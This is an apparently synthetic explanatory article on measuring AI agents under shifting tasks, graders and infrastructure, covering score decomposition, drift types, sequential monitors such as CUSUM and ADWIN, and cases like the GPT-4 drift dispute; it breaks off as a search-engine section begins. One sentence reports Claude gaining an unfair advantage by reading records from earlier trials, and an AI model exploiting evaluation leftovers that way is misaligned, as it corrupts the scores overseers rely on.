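# Evaluating AI agents when the tasks change during measurement

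## What an agent's score measures, and what can change beneath it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running code or querying a database, and choosing each action based on earlier results. Developers measure agents by giving them many tasks and reporting the percentage they complete. That percentage depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. Evaluations often run for months on live workloads, benchmarks that add new problems, or questions about current events, so the tasks used for one month's score differ from those used for the next. The score can therefore change without any change in the agent, and it can also stay the same when the agent has got worse.

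### Agents, tasks and runs

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at the task is a trial, or run. A grader scores each run. The grader may be a suite of software tests, another language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The guide treats an agent as a model working together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Putting the same model in a new harness therefore makes a new agent. Because a model's output varies between runs, each task has a success rate, the proportion of runs that succeed. It might be 90% on one task and 50% on another.

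Some agents also change during the measurement. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) surveys the ways this happens: training continues after deployment, an optimiser rewrites the prompt, the agent edits its own code or instructions, or a memory persists from one task to the next. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds up such a memory as a library of reusable skills. The system in *EvoTest* (2025) revises the prompt, the memory, the settings and the routines for using tools, but not the model's trained weights. An agent that changes in any of these ways is adaptive. Its score is an average over a sequence of slightly different agents, and the order of the tasks matters because a lesson from one task can help only on later ones.

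### The score as a weighted average

Sort the tasks into types. Write wₖ for the share of tasks that belong to type k, and rₖ for the agent's success rate on that type. The score is then

S = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Its score is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If 80% of next month's tasks are easy, its score rises 12 points, to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, even though it hasn't improved at either kind of task.

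Demographers met this problem long ago in death rates, because a town with many old people has a high death rate even if its people are healthy for their age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the solution that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. With a prime marking the later period, it splits the change in the score exactly in two:

S′ − S = Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) × (rₖ + r′ₖ)/2 + Σₖ (r′ₖ − rₖ) × (wₖ + w′ₖ)/2

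The first sum is the part due to shares, with each change in share weighted by the average of the two success rates. The second is the part due to success rates, with each change in rate weighted by the average of the two shares. In the example, the first sum is 12 points and the second is zero.

Suppose the agent also gets worse, and its success on easy tasks falls from 90% to 80% while its success on hard tasks stays at 50%. With 80% easy tasks, it scores 74%, four points above where it started. Kitagawa's split attributes +10.5 points to the change in shares and −6.5 to the change in success rates. Other weights are possible. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the mix first, at the old success rates, and then changes the rates on the new mix. Kitagawa also gave a version that weights both changes by the old values and reports the remainder as an interaction.

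| Way of splitting the 4-point rise | Shares | Success rates | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights | +10.5 | −6.5 | none |
| Mix first, then rates | +12 | −8 | none |
| Old weights throughout | +12 | −5 | −3 |

Every set of weights shows that the agent got worse even though its score improved. The estimated size of the decline depends on the weights, and the estimates differ more when task shares and success rates change a lot together, so an evaluator should choose the weights before looking at the results.

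The split holds arithmetically for any two periods, but that isn't enough to interpret it as cause and effect. An adaptive agent that meets more easy tasks gets more practice on them, so a change in the shares can itself change the success rates, and this effect appears in the formula's second sum.

The success rate for a type of task also depends on how broadly the type is defined. Suppose "easy" covers both one-line fixes and half-day repairs, and the agent succeeds less often on the repairs. If repairs become more common, the success rate on "easy" falls even though the agent does as well as before on each kind of job. Narrower types fix this problem but leave fewer runs in each. With 20 runs of a type and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

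The comparison also requires overlap. Each agent must have faced every type of task being compared or, for one agent over time, every type must occur in both periods. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method based on this condition. In one example, a model that predicts whether a person has a job is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method constructs a shared population by weighting each kind of person in proportion to w w′/(w + w′), where w and w′ are that kind's shares of the two states' populations. The weight is zero for anyone found in only one state. Where no ready-made types exist, a classifier is trained to predict which state a record comes from, and the records it cannot confidently assign to either state count as shared. The drop in accuracy is then split into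 three steps: from the old population to the shared one at the old error rates, from the old error rates to the new on the shared population, and from the shared population to the new one. The last step includes the model's errors on people who were rare or absent in West Virginia. Reweighting cannot provide an earlier success rate for those who were absent.

### What can move

A task-mix shift changes the shares of task types but not the agent's success rate on each type. It is a form of covariate shift, which *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(x), while the probability of each outcome given the input, P(y|x), stays fixed. Here x is the task and y is success or failure.

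In a difficulty shift, the same type of task becomes easier or harder for an unchanged agent, as when a website that the agent must use adds a login step. In an agent change, the agent itself changes through learning, memory, a new model version or a fault in the servers that run it. Both change P(y|x), so both are usually called concept drift, and both enter the formula through rₖ. An evaluator cannot tell them apart using only one agent's results on fresh tasks, and must hold either the tasks or the agent fixed. One method is to repeat a fixed set of anchor tasks in every period, since a falling score on these suggests that the agent has changed. The evaluator can also run a frozen copy of the agent, which is a saved version that no longer learns. If its score falls, the cause is probably a change in the tasks.

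Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, occurs in problems where the right answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Diseases become more or less common, while the symptoms of each stay the same. For an agent that diagnoses faults from error messages, the faults are the natural task types. Label shift also changes the share of each type, but the evaluator can measure that change directly only after somebody has established the right answers.

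Researchers use the term "concept drift" differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and separates virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the outcome given the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both at once were rarer, and considered them so hard as to be "impossible to solve". Cai and colleagues instead assume that shifts in practice combine the two. Moreno-Torres and colleagues were considering classifiers that have to work under new conditions. Dividing a change in score between the two kinds of drift is less demanding, and is possible with graded results from both periods and enough overlap between their tasks.

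The grader can change as well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic counts the harness as part of the agent, so the 53-point rise reflects changes to both the grader and the agent.

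The last thing that can change is the environment, meaning the machines, software and data around the agent. In Anthropic's internal experiments, described in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous machine resources. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of that version's 89 tasks and note that environments drift after release as outside software changes. Their repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order). So a change that affects all agents alike may spoil comparisons between dates but have little effect on comparisons made on one date. Live systems also have faults that don't appear in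 error logs. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a service that timed out and returned old or default values in the correct format, after which the downstream system approved requests it should have refused.

Shifts also differ in their timing. A sudden shift happens at one point, as when a supplier replaces the model overnight. In a gradual shift, old and new conditions coexist for a while before the new ones take over. In a recurring shift, earlier conditions return; *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example. Some authors also distinguish incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) illustrates it with fraudsters who gradually move from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. A before-and-after comparison suits a sudden shift but measures a gradual one less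 clearly, because the "after" period still includes old tasks. For a seasonal workload, the right baseline may be the same month last year.

### Which tasks count

The effective population is the set of tasks that count toward an agent's score after selection, refusals, missing results and exclusions. An agent that solves 63 of 100 tasks and refuses 10 scores 63% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 70% if the evaluator drops them.

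Whether dropped results distort the score depends on why they were dropped, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the standard cases. Results dropped purely at random cause no shift. If the chance of being dropped depends only on known features of the task, the mix of tasks may shift, but the evaluator can correct for this by weighting each remaining result by one over its probability of being kept. If the chance also depends on the outcome, for instance because failing runs crash more often, any kind of shift can follow and this weighting is not enough. The weighting also fails when results from a whole class of tasks are always dropped.

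Benchmark maintainers also change the task population. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks, down from 74, with eight removed and 20 revised. The maintainers removed saturated tasks, on which agents had little left to gain, and this alone lowers the average score. They also report that the remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceeded the length limit.

### What a confidence interval covers

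Evaluators often attach a 95% confidence interval to a score S. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies this by treating the questions as independent random draws from a much larger, unseen population. For n pass-or-fail results, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n), and the interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of S. With 400 tasks, a score of 70% has an interval from about 65.5% to 74.5%.

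In the month with more easy tasks, the agent scored 82%, again on 400 tasks. The 12-point gap between the months is four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation, yet the agent did not change. The confidence interval accounts for sampling 400 tasks from that month's population, but not for a different population next month, a different grader or a slower machine. Sampling more tasks from that month would narrow the interval, but the score would still apply only to that month.

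Independence can fail even when the task population stays the same. Reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and on one such test, DROP, Miller found a true standard error of 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44. Runs that share a machine can fail together when it runs short of memory, and Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier trials. An adaptive agent breaks independence by design, because each run depends on earlier ones. Miller computes the standard error from groups of related questions, which accounts for dependence within groups as long as the groups are independent draws from one population. Similarly, in research on data streams, *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) assumes that data are independent and identically distributed within one concept, but not across a drift.

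Repeating a test averages out ordinary noise but does not correct for a shift in the tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and found that the score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass they picked. More runs would reduce that variation. Estimating accuracy on a wider set of tasks does not correct for a shift either. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar ones. The second estimate needs a larger margin of error, but it still applies to only one universe of questions.

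### Three questions

An evaluator with a changing score may want to know whether anything has shifted, which of two agents is better on a common population of tasks, or how an agent will do next, and each question needs different evidence. Results in time order can be enough to raise an alarm, but the alarm does not identify the cause. To compare agents, Miller advises running both on the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. Where that is impossible, the evaluator can standardise the scores by recomputing both with the same share of each task type. This requires results from both agents on every type included, and it sometimes reverses the ranking. To predict how an agent will do next, the evaluator needs the future share of each task type and the agent's future success rate on it.

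The agent's score rose from 70% to 82% because a larger share of the tasks was easy. On any fixed mix of tasks, it would score the same as before. If its success rates on easy and hard tasks stay the same, it could score anywhere from 50% to 90% next month, depending on the share of easy tasks.

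## Detecting a drop in a stream of graded results

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks a day, and a grader marks each one pass or fail. The agent has passed 80% of them for months, but then its success rate falls to 70% and stays there. Its operators see only the daily scores, which vary even when the success rate doesn't. At a steady 80%, the agent would still score 72% or worse about one day a month. The operators need a monitor, which is a rule for deciding when bad results justify an alarm. It should have a short detection delay, measured as the number of tasks between the drop and the alarm, and it should raise few false alarms. Reducing one usually increases the other.

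### Why repeated tests give false alarms

The simplest monitor tests each day whether the score is significantly below 80%, at the usual 5% level. If the agent hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm on any one day is 5%. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Repeatedly testing all the results so far as new ones arrive has the same fault. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams with a constant success rate of 60% and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound, which should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong that often when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it as each stream grew to 1,000 results, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%.

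*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same problem in evaluations of language models. Developers check a language model that grades results, called a judge, by comparing its scores with human ones. According to Li, the usual check is a test at the 5% level on a moving window of recent results, repeated after every new result. Among streams in which nothing changed, this check raised a false alarm on 75% of those from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

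A stricter level reduces false alarms but also makes real falls harder to detect. Dividing the 5% among 30 daily tests leaves about 0.17% for each, which brings the chance of a false alarm during the month back to 5%. But the daily score must then drop to about 68%, instead of 73%, to trigger an alarm. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% scores that low on only slightly more than a third of days. Each test also uses only that day's results, so a week of scores around 71% may never trigger an alarm.

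### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence forward from one task to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. The evaluator names two success rates, here the old 80% and a feared 70%, and scores each result by how much better the second rate explains it. A pass has probability 0.7 at the lower rate and 0.8 at the higher one, so it adds ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134. A failure has probability 0.3 or 0.2, so it adds ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.405. If the sum goes below zero, the evaluator resets it to zero:

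Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is the amount that task t adds to the sum. Starting from zero, a failure, two passes and another failure take the sum to 0.405, 0.272, 0.138 and 0.544. Four more passes bring it down to 0.010, and a fifth resets it to zero. Without the reset, months of good results would push the sum far below zero, and later failures would have to make up that deficit before they could trigger an alarm.

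At 80% success, the sum changes by an average of 0.8 × (−0.134) + 0.2 × 0.405 = −0.026 per task, so it keeps returning to zero. At 70%, it rises by an average of 0.0282 per task. If the alarm sounds when the sum reaches ln 1000, or 6.91, the average delay is roughly 6.91/0.0282 = 245 tasks, or two and a half days, with a standard deviation of about 140 tasks.

A betting argument explains the choice of ln 1000. Suppose a gambler stakes €1 against the claim that the agent still passes 80% of its tasks. Each pass multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever turning €1 into €1,000 to at most 1 in 1,000.

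CUSUM in effect starts a new gambler before every task and tracks the richest, whose wealth is e raised to the power C. With so many gamblers, one will eventually get rich by luck, so the guarantee is weaker. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) state it for a family of such monitors in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, the average number of tasks before a false alarm is at least 1/α, which here is 1,000 tasks, or ten days.

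The true average is much longer. A standard approximation for a threshold h is (eʰ − h − 1) divided by the average loss per task before the fall, which was 0.026. This gives about 39,000 tasks, more than a year's work for the agent.

| Threshold | Guaranteed average run before a false alarm | Approximate average run | Approximate delay after a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 100 tasks | 3,700 tasks | 163 tasks |
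| ln 1,000 | 1,000 tasks | 39,000 tasks | 245 tasks |
| ln 10,000 | 10,000 tasks | 390,000 tasks | 327 tasks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 82 tasks to the delay in detecting a drop. Over those tasks, the agent fails about eight more than it would have before the drop. For most uses, the reduction in false alarms is worth the extra failures.

The delay depends more on the size of the fall. A fall to 60% would trigger this monitor after about 84 tasks. A fall to 76% might not trigger it for a very long time, because the sum tends to rise only when the success rate is below 75.2%. Building the monitor around 75% instead of 70% makes it able to detect smaller falls, but it then needs about 940 tasks to detect a fall to 75%.

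CUSUM also depends on an accurate estimate of the old success rate. An estimate of 80% from 400 tasks has a margin of error of four points. If the true rate had been 75% from the start, the sum would have no tendency to fall, and it would eventually reach the threshold even if the agent never changed.

Results may depend on one another, as long as the chance that the next task fails, given everything so far, stays at 20% or less. An outage breaks this condition, because one failure then makes the next more likely. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests monitoring streams of interactions with a language model for changes in the distribution of each observation given the earlier ones. It also allows for conditions that keep changing after the shift.

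### An adaptive window

ADWIN, which stands for adaptive windowing, doesn't need either success rate in advance. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and, after each new one, considers every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the success rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it drops results from the old end. In the simplest version,

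ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. While the success rate is steady, the window grows and its average becomes more precise. After a fall, the window shrinks until it holds mostly recent results, so its average also serves as an estimate of the new rate.

This flexibility makes ADWIN slower. With δ at 5% and 1,000 earlier results, a fall from 80% to 70% exceeds the limit only after about 1,600 further results. With 10,000 earlier results, it takes about 730. A version that uses the variance of the results is somewhat faster. δ caps the chance of a false alarm at each step, not over the life of the monitor, but the limit is cautious enough that false alarms are rarer than δ would allow. ADWIN also reacts to improvements, so the evaluator has to check the direction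 of the change.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

A drop in success rate from 80% to 79% may be real but too small to justify an alert. Podkopaev and Ramdas built a test that raises an alarm only when the failure rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. It relies on a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. One way to construct such a sequence is to have an imaginary gambler bet against each possible failure rate, then keep the rates whose gamblers have not won much money.

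The evaluator first computes an upper confidence bound on the old failure rate. In one simulation, 1,000 earlier results put this bound about 2.5 points above the estimate. For an agent with an estimated old failure rate of 20%, the bound would be 22.5%, and adding a tolerance of 5 points would set the alarm level at 27.5%. After each new result, the evaluator recomputes the lower end of the confidence sequence for the current failure rate and raises an alarm if it exceeds 27.5%. A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. If each has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

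The test does not assume any particular kind of shift. It requires independent results. The loss must also have a known maximum, as pass-or-fail grades do. The test still works when grades arrive late, although this further delays detection.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, fed it clean or distorted ones in batches of 50, and set the tolerance at 10 points. Over 50 runs for each distortion, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though to a person it looks like the mildest. They also tested a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each photograph, which should include the right label 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered the alarm.

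An alarm that ignores small changes takes longer to detect moderate ones. If the agent's failure rate rises to 30%, it is only 2.5 points above the alarm level of 27.5%. An ordinary one-sided 95% bound would need about 900 tasks to tell the two rates apart, and a confidence sequence would need more.

Averaging since the start of monitoring makes this worse. If the agent completes 1,000 tasks at the old rate before it gets worse, its running failure rate takes another 3,000 tasks to reach 27.5%, so the alarm cannot sound reliably before then. To fix this, the evaluator can start a new test at every task and sound the alarm when any of the tests detects an increase, much as CUSUM does. This replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a limit on their average frequency. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies confidence sequences to change detection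 and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the failure rate increases more.

### Streams without grades

All these monitors need grades. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) identifies this as the major restriction on early methods such as ADWIN, because the right answers are usually not available when the monitor needs them. A lender learns only years later whether a loan was sound, and people may never check most of an agent's reports.

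One response is to monitor the inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of testing whether new inputs come from the same distribution as old ones. Images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so each method first reduces them to a few numbers. The best method overall used the probabilities that an existing classifier assigns to each label. It compared old and new values for each label separately, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, and corrected for the number of comparisons. With 20 new images, it detected large shifts a little more than half the time. It needed 500 images to detect medium shifts at the same rate, and 10,000 to detect small ones.

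A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects turned between 0° and 175°, then gave it new ones turned between 180° and 355°. Their tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes lean differently in the two sets, but this shift was also harmless. To judge the harm, the researchers propose grading the new examples that look least like the old ones. This still requires some grading, but far less than grading every result.

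A harmful change may also leave the inputs unchanged, so that no test on them can detect it. For example, if a website adds a login step that the agent cannot handle, users keep making the same requests but the agent starts failing to complete them.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing grades with predictions. A second model, trained on old graded cases, predicts the size of the first model's error. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag cases that are likely bad. It sets the cut-off so that at most 20% of the flags on old data are false, then uses a confidence sequence to track the share of cases that are flagged.

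The guarantee relies on the fact that the share of bad cases is at least the share of flagged cases minus the share of false flags. Counting false flags requires grades, so the method instead subtracts the share found in the old data. The guarantee holds if false flags do not, on average, become more common. In tests on shifts created from four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

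The results were weaker on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income in each US state in 2014, then applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, compared with 1% for averaging, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

The condition on false flags protects only against false alarms. Because the second model receives only the inputs, it makes the same predictions for the same requests whether or not the website has added a login step. The method can therefore detect a shift towards tasks that were already hard, but not a change in task difficulty or in the agent that leaves the requests unchanged.

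*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two monitors side by side. One tracks only the inputs. The other also uses the right answers to compare the model's error on each new case with its errors on older ones. When the first monitor detects a shift in the inputs, the second reweights the older cases to resemble the new ones. If the errors then look normal, the method raises no alarm. If both monitors react strongly, the diagnosis is a shift in the inputs too extreme for reweighting to correct. If only the second reacts, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

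WATCH partly addresses a finding by Podkopaev and Ramdas that an earlier monitor of the same family reacted in much the same way to harmless and harmful slow drifts. On medical spending data with a harmless shift in the inputs, the earlier monitor raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

Prinster and colleagues also report that WATCH detects harmful changes over three times as fast as the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. On the medical data, WATCH took 116 cases on average and the older test took 537. But that version of the older test averages all results since monitoring began. The version that starts a new test at every case took 111, compared with 102 for the matching version of WATCH. On a second dataset these two versions were nearly equal (154 and 156), and on a third WATCH was faster (143 against 193). Most of the advantage therefore comes from not averaging in old results. WATCH also needs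 grades, because the monitor that detects harm uses them.

### Monitoring language models and agents

Language models are harder to monitor because their inputs and outputs are free text, which can change in endless ways. Zhou and colleagues handle this by choosing what to test for as the texts arrive. Before each new text, a model proposes a difference between recent and older texts, such as "mentions the atmosphere of the restaurant", and bets on it. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the monitor fixes each bet before seeing the text that settles it. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large sample from before the change, but in their experiments a sample of 30 was enough.

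They applied it to clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe in a rheumatology department, using records from the 60 days on either side of a known model update. Monitors that adapted in this way detected the update faster than those with a fixed measure. The alarm was correct, but the change was largely an improvement rather than a decline in quality. After the update, doctors made fewer edits to restructure the notes or remove irrelevant material, and many said the notes were better.

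CUSUM can also run inside a single task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits a model of normal behaviour to an agent's healthy runs and adds up how surprising each later step is under that model. The method needs no examples of failure, and an early alarm may leave time to repair the run.

Such signals can mislead when a model's replies stay coherent while its accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed sessions in which accuracy fell after the model switched from a fresh prompt to a growing dialogue history. Two measures that need no grades rose at the same time, because the replies became more alike and stayed coherent from one to the next. An alarm set for falling coherence would not have gone off. Another measure, consistency, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after most of the accuracy had been lost.

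As a compromise, Li has an inexpensive judge grade every answer and a more accurate, expensive one grade a random sample. Li then uses the average gap between their scores on the sample to correct the inexpensive judge's scores on the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the same idea to the running failure rate that Podkopaev and Ramdas track.

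In Li's experiments, this approach detected a drop in quality on one topic at 21% to 43% of the cost of grading everything with the expensive judge. It had to monitor each topic separately. A single monitor for the whole stream never detected a mild drop on one topic, because good results on the other topics diluted it.

### Finding out what moved

When a graded monitor raises an alarm, the evaluator knows that the agent is failing more often, but not why. The evaluator can hold the tasks fixed by repeating anchor tasks, and hold the agent fixed by running a frozen copy of it. Doing both gives a two-by-two design, in which the old and current agents each run on the old and current tasks. The table shows how three causes can produce the same fall from 80% to 70%.

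| What happened | Old agent, old tasks | Old agent, current tasks | Current agent, old tasks | Current agent, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks became harder | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| The agent got worse | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| The agent got worse only at something the current tasks require | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

In the last row, neither the current agent's results on the anchor tasks nor the frozen copy's results on current tasks drop. The problem appears only when the two agents are compared on current tasks, for instance because an update has broken a tool that the old tasks never used. An evaluator would blame the tasks if they had only the anchor results, and the agent if they had only the frozen copy's results.

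Real results are noisier than this. With 400 separate runs in each cell, the margin of error is about 6 points for a difference between two cells and about 8 points for the pattern in the last row, which depends on all four cells. Giving both agents the same tasks narrows these margins, because easy and hard tasks affect both scores alike.

The evaluator should use the same grader, machines and software for all four cells, and keep the original record of the old agent's score on the old tasks. If the old agent once scored 80% and now scores 70%, something that all four cells share has changed. A frozen copy preserves only the agent's own files. If the agent calls a model on a supplier's server, and the supplier changes or withdraws that model, the copy is no longer equivalent to the original agent.

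An adaptive agent that stores what it learns from the anchor tasks will score higher on them with practice, even if it is getting worse at everything else. The evaluator can prevent this by running the anchors on a temporary copy of the agent and deleting the copy's memory afterwards.

A change in the judge can look like a change in the agent or the tasks. Li detects it with a different kind of anchor, a fixed set of old answers that people have already graded. The judge grades one of them again after every fifth new answer. Changes in the agent can't affect these old answers, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

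Li tested this on streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the first 300. When a newer model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the agent, but the new judge was more lenient, so a monitor looking for falling scores would not have raised an alarm anyway. A stricter judge was a better test because it lowered scores. The method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. Those runs used 200 human-graded answers and treated the judge as the cause if the judge's alarm sounded up to 300 answers after the main one. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores and used 50 human-graded answers, rechecked a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the agent in most runs.

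### The dispute over GPT-4

A well-known 2023 dispute shows how much the choice of anchor tasks matters. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In their first arithmetic test, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

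All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated it with 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI Snake Oil). The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on primes and 0% on composites, even if it can't tell them apart. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the drop to a change in the model's default guess and considered both versions equally bad at the task.

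Chen and colleagues later reported a test that included both primes and composites, in which accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix, which fits the June result but not the March one, so the two sides still disagreed about how good the March version had been. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version reasoning step by step less often when asked to.

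In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence the model had lost capability, although it now needed slightly different prompts. Both sides therefore accepted that its behaviour had changed. If a company's agent sends the model a fixed prompt, such a change can lower the agent's success rate as much as a loss of capability would, but rewriting the prompt may be enough to restore it.

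Anchor tasks should therefore include every type of task that matters, and the evaluator should report a success rate for each type. Even then, an average can stay steady while gains on some questions hide losses on others, and users who depend on the questions that got worse are worse off. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) asked successive versions of commercial models each question 50 times to find the individual questions on which a new version does worse. Repeating the tasks often also helps. *ChatLog* (2023) put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT every month, and some of them every day, because comparing two dates cannot show when between them a change happened.

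### Faults in the servers

A model can also get worse without anyone intending to change it. In September 2025 Anthropic described three infrastructure faults that "intermittently degraded Claude's response quality" between August and early September (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. One fault affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, according to an earlier notice that Willison also quotes. Engineers later found that the second fault had also affected Opus 3 (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). Anthropic serves its models on three hardware platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports discussion of how hard this makes it to keep quality consistent.

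Comparing the current agent with a frozen copy on the same servers won't reveal a fault like this, because both get worse. The results of the two-by-two design would then look as if the current tasks had become harder, unless the evaluator noticed that the frozen copy scored lower than its recorded score on the old tasks. Because the faults were intermittent, a single run of the anchor tasks could have missed them.

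Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect in an overall score. Suppose a fault affects 5% of the agent's tasks and cuts its success rate on them from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls only to 78%, and the CUSUM built for a fall to 70% will probably not raise an alarm for a very long time. A separate CUSUM for the affected tasks would raise one after about 36 of them, or about a week at five a day. The evaluator can set one up only if the records show which server, model version or product handled each task.

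In a second episode, in 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and two related products, and said that it had resolved all of them by 20 April. The API through which other companies use the models was unaffected. InfoQ notes in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. Anchor tasks sent straight to the model would not have revealed the problem, because the changes were in the software around it. An evaluator would have had to run the anchors through Claude Code itself, with the same settings as the users who complained.

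Outsiders can cheaply check whether a supplier has changed a model, but not whether the change did any harm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method of requesting a single token (a word or part of a word) and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. It costs an estimated $0.14 a year, against $146 and $332 for two other methods. Its developers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and detected likely changes. They had no record of the actual changes, so they asked some of the providers to confirm the ones they had detected.

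## Search systems compared on a changing document collection

A search engine's score depends on the queries people type, the documents it can return, and the judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. All three change while the engine is in use. Repeating a set of anchor queries is therefore less informative for search engines than for other agents, because an old query may have new right answers or its old ones may have disappeared.

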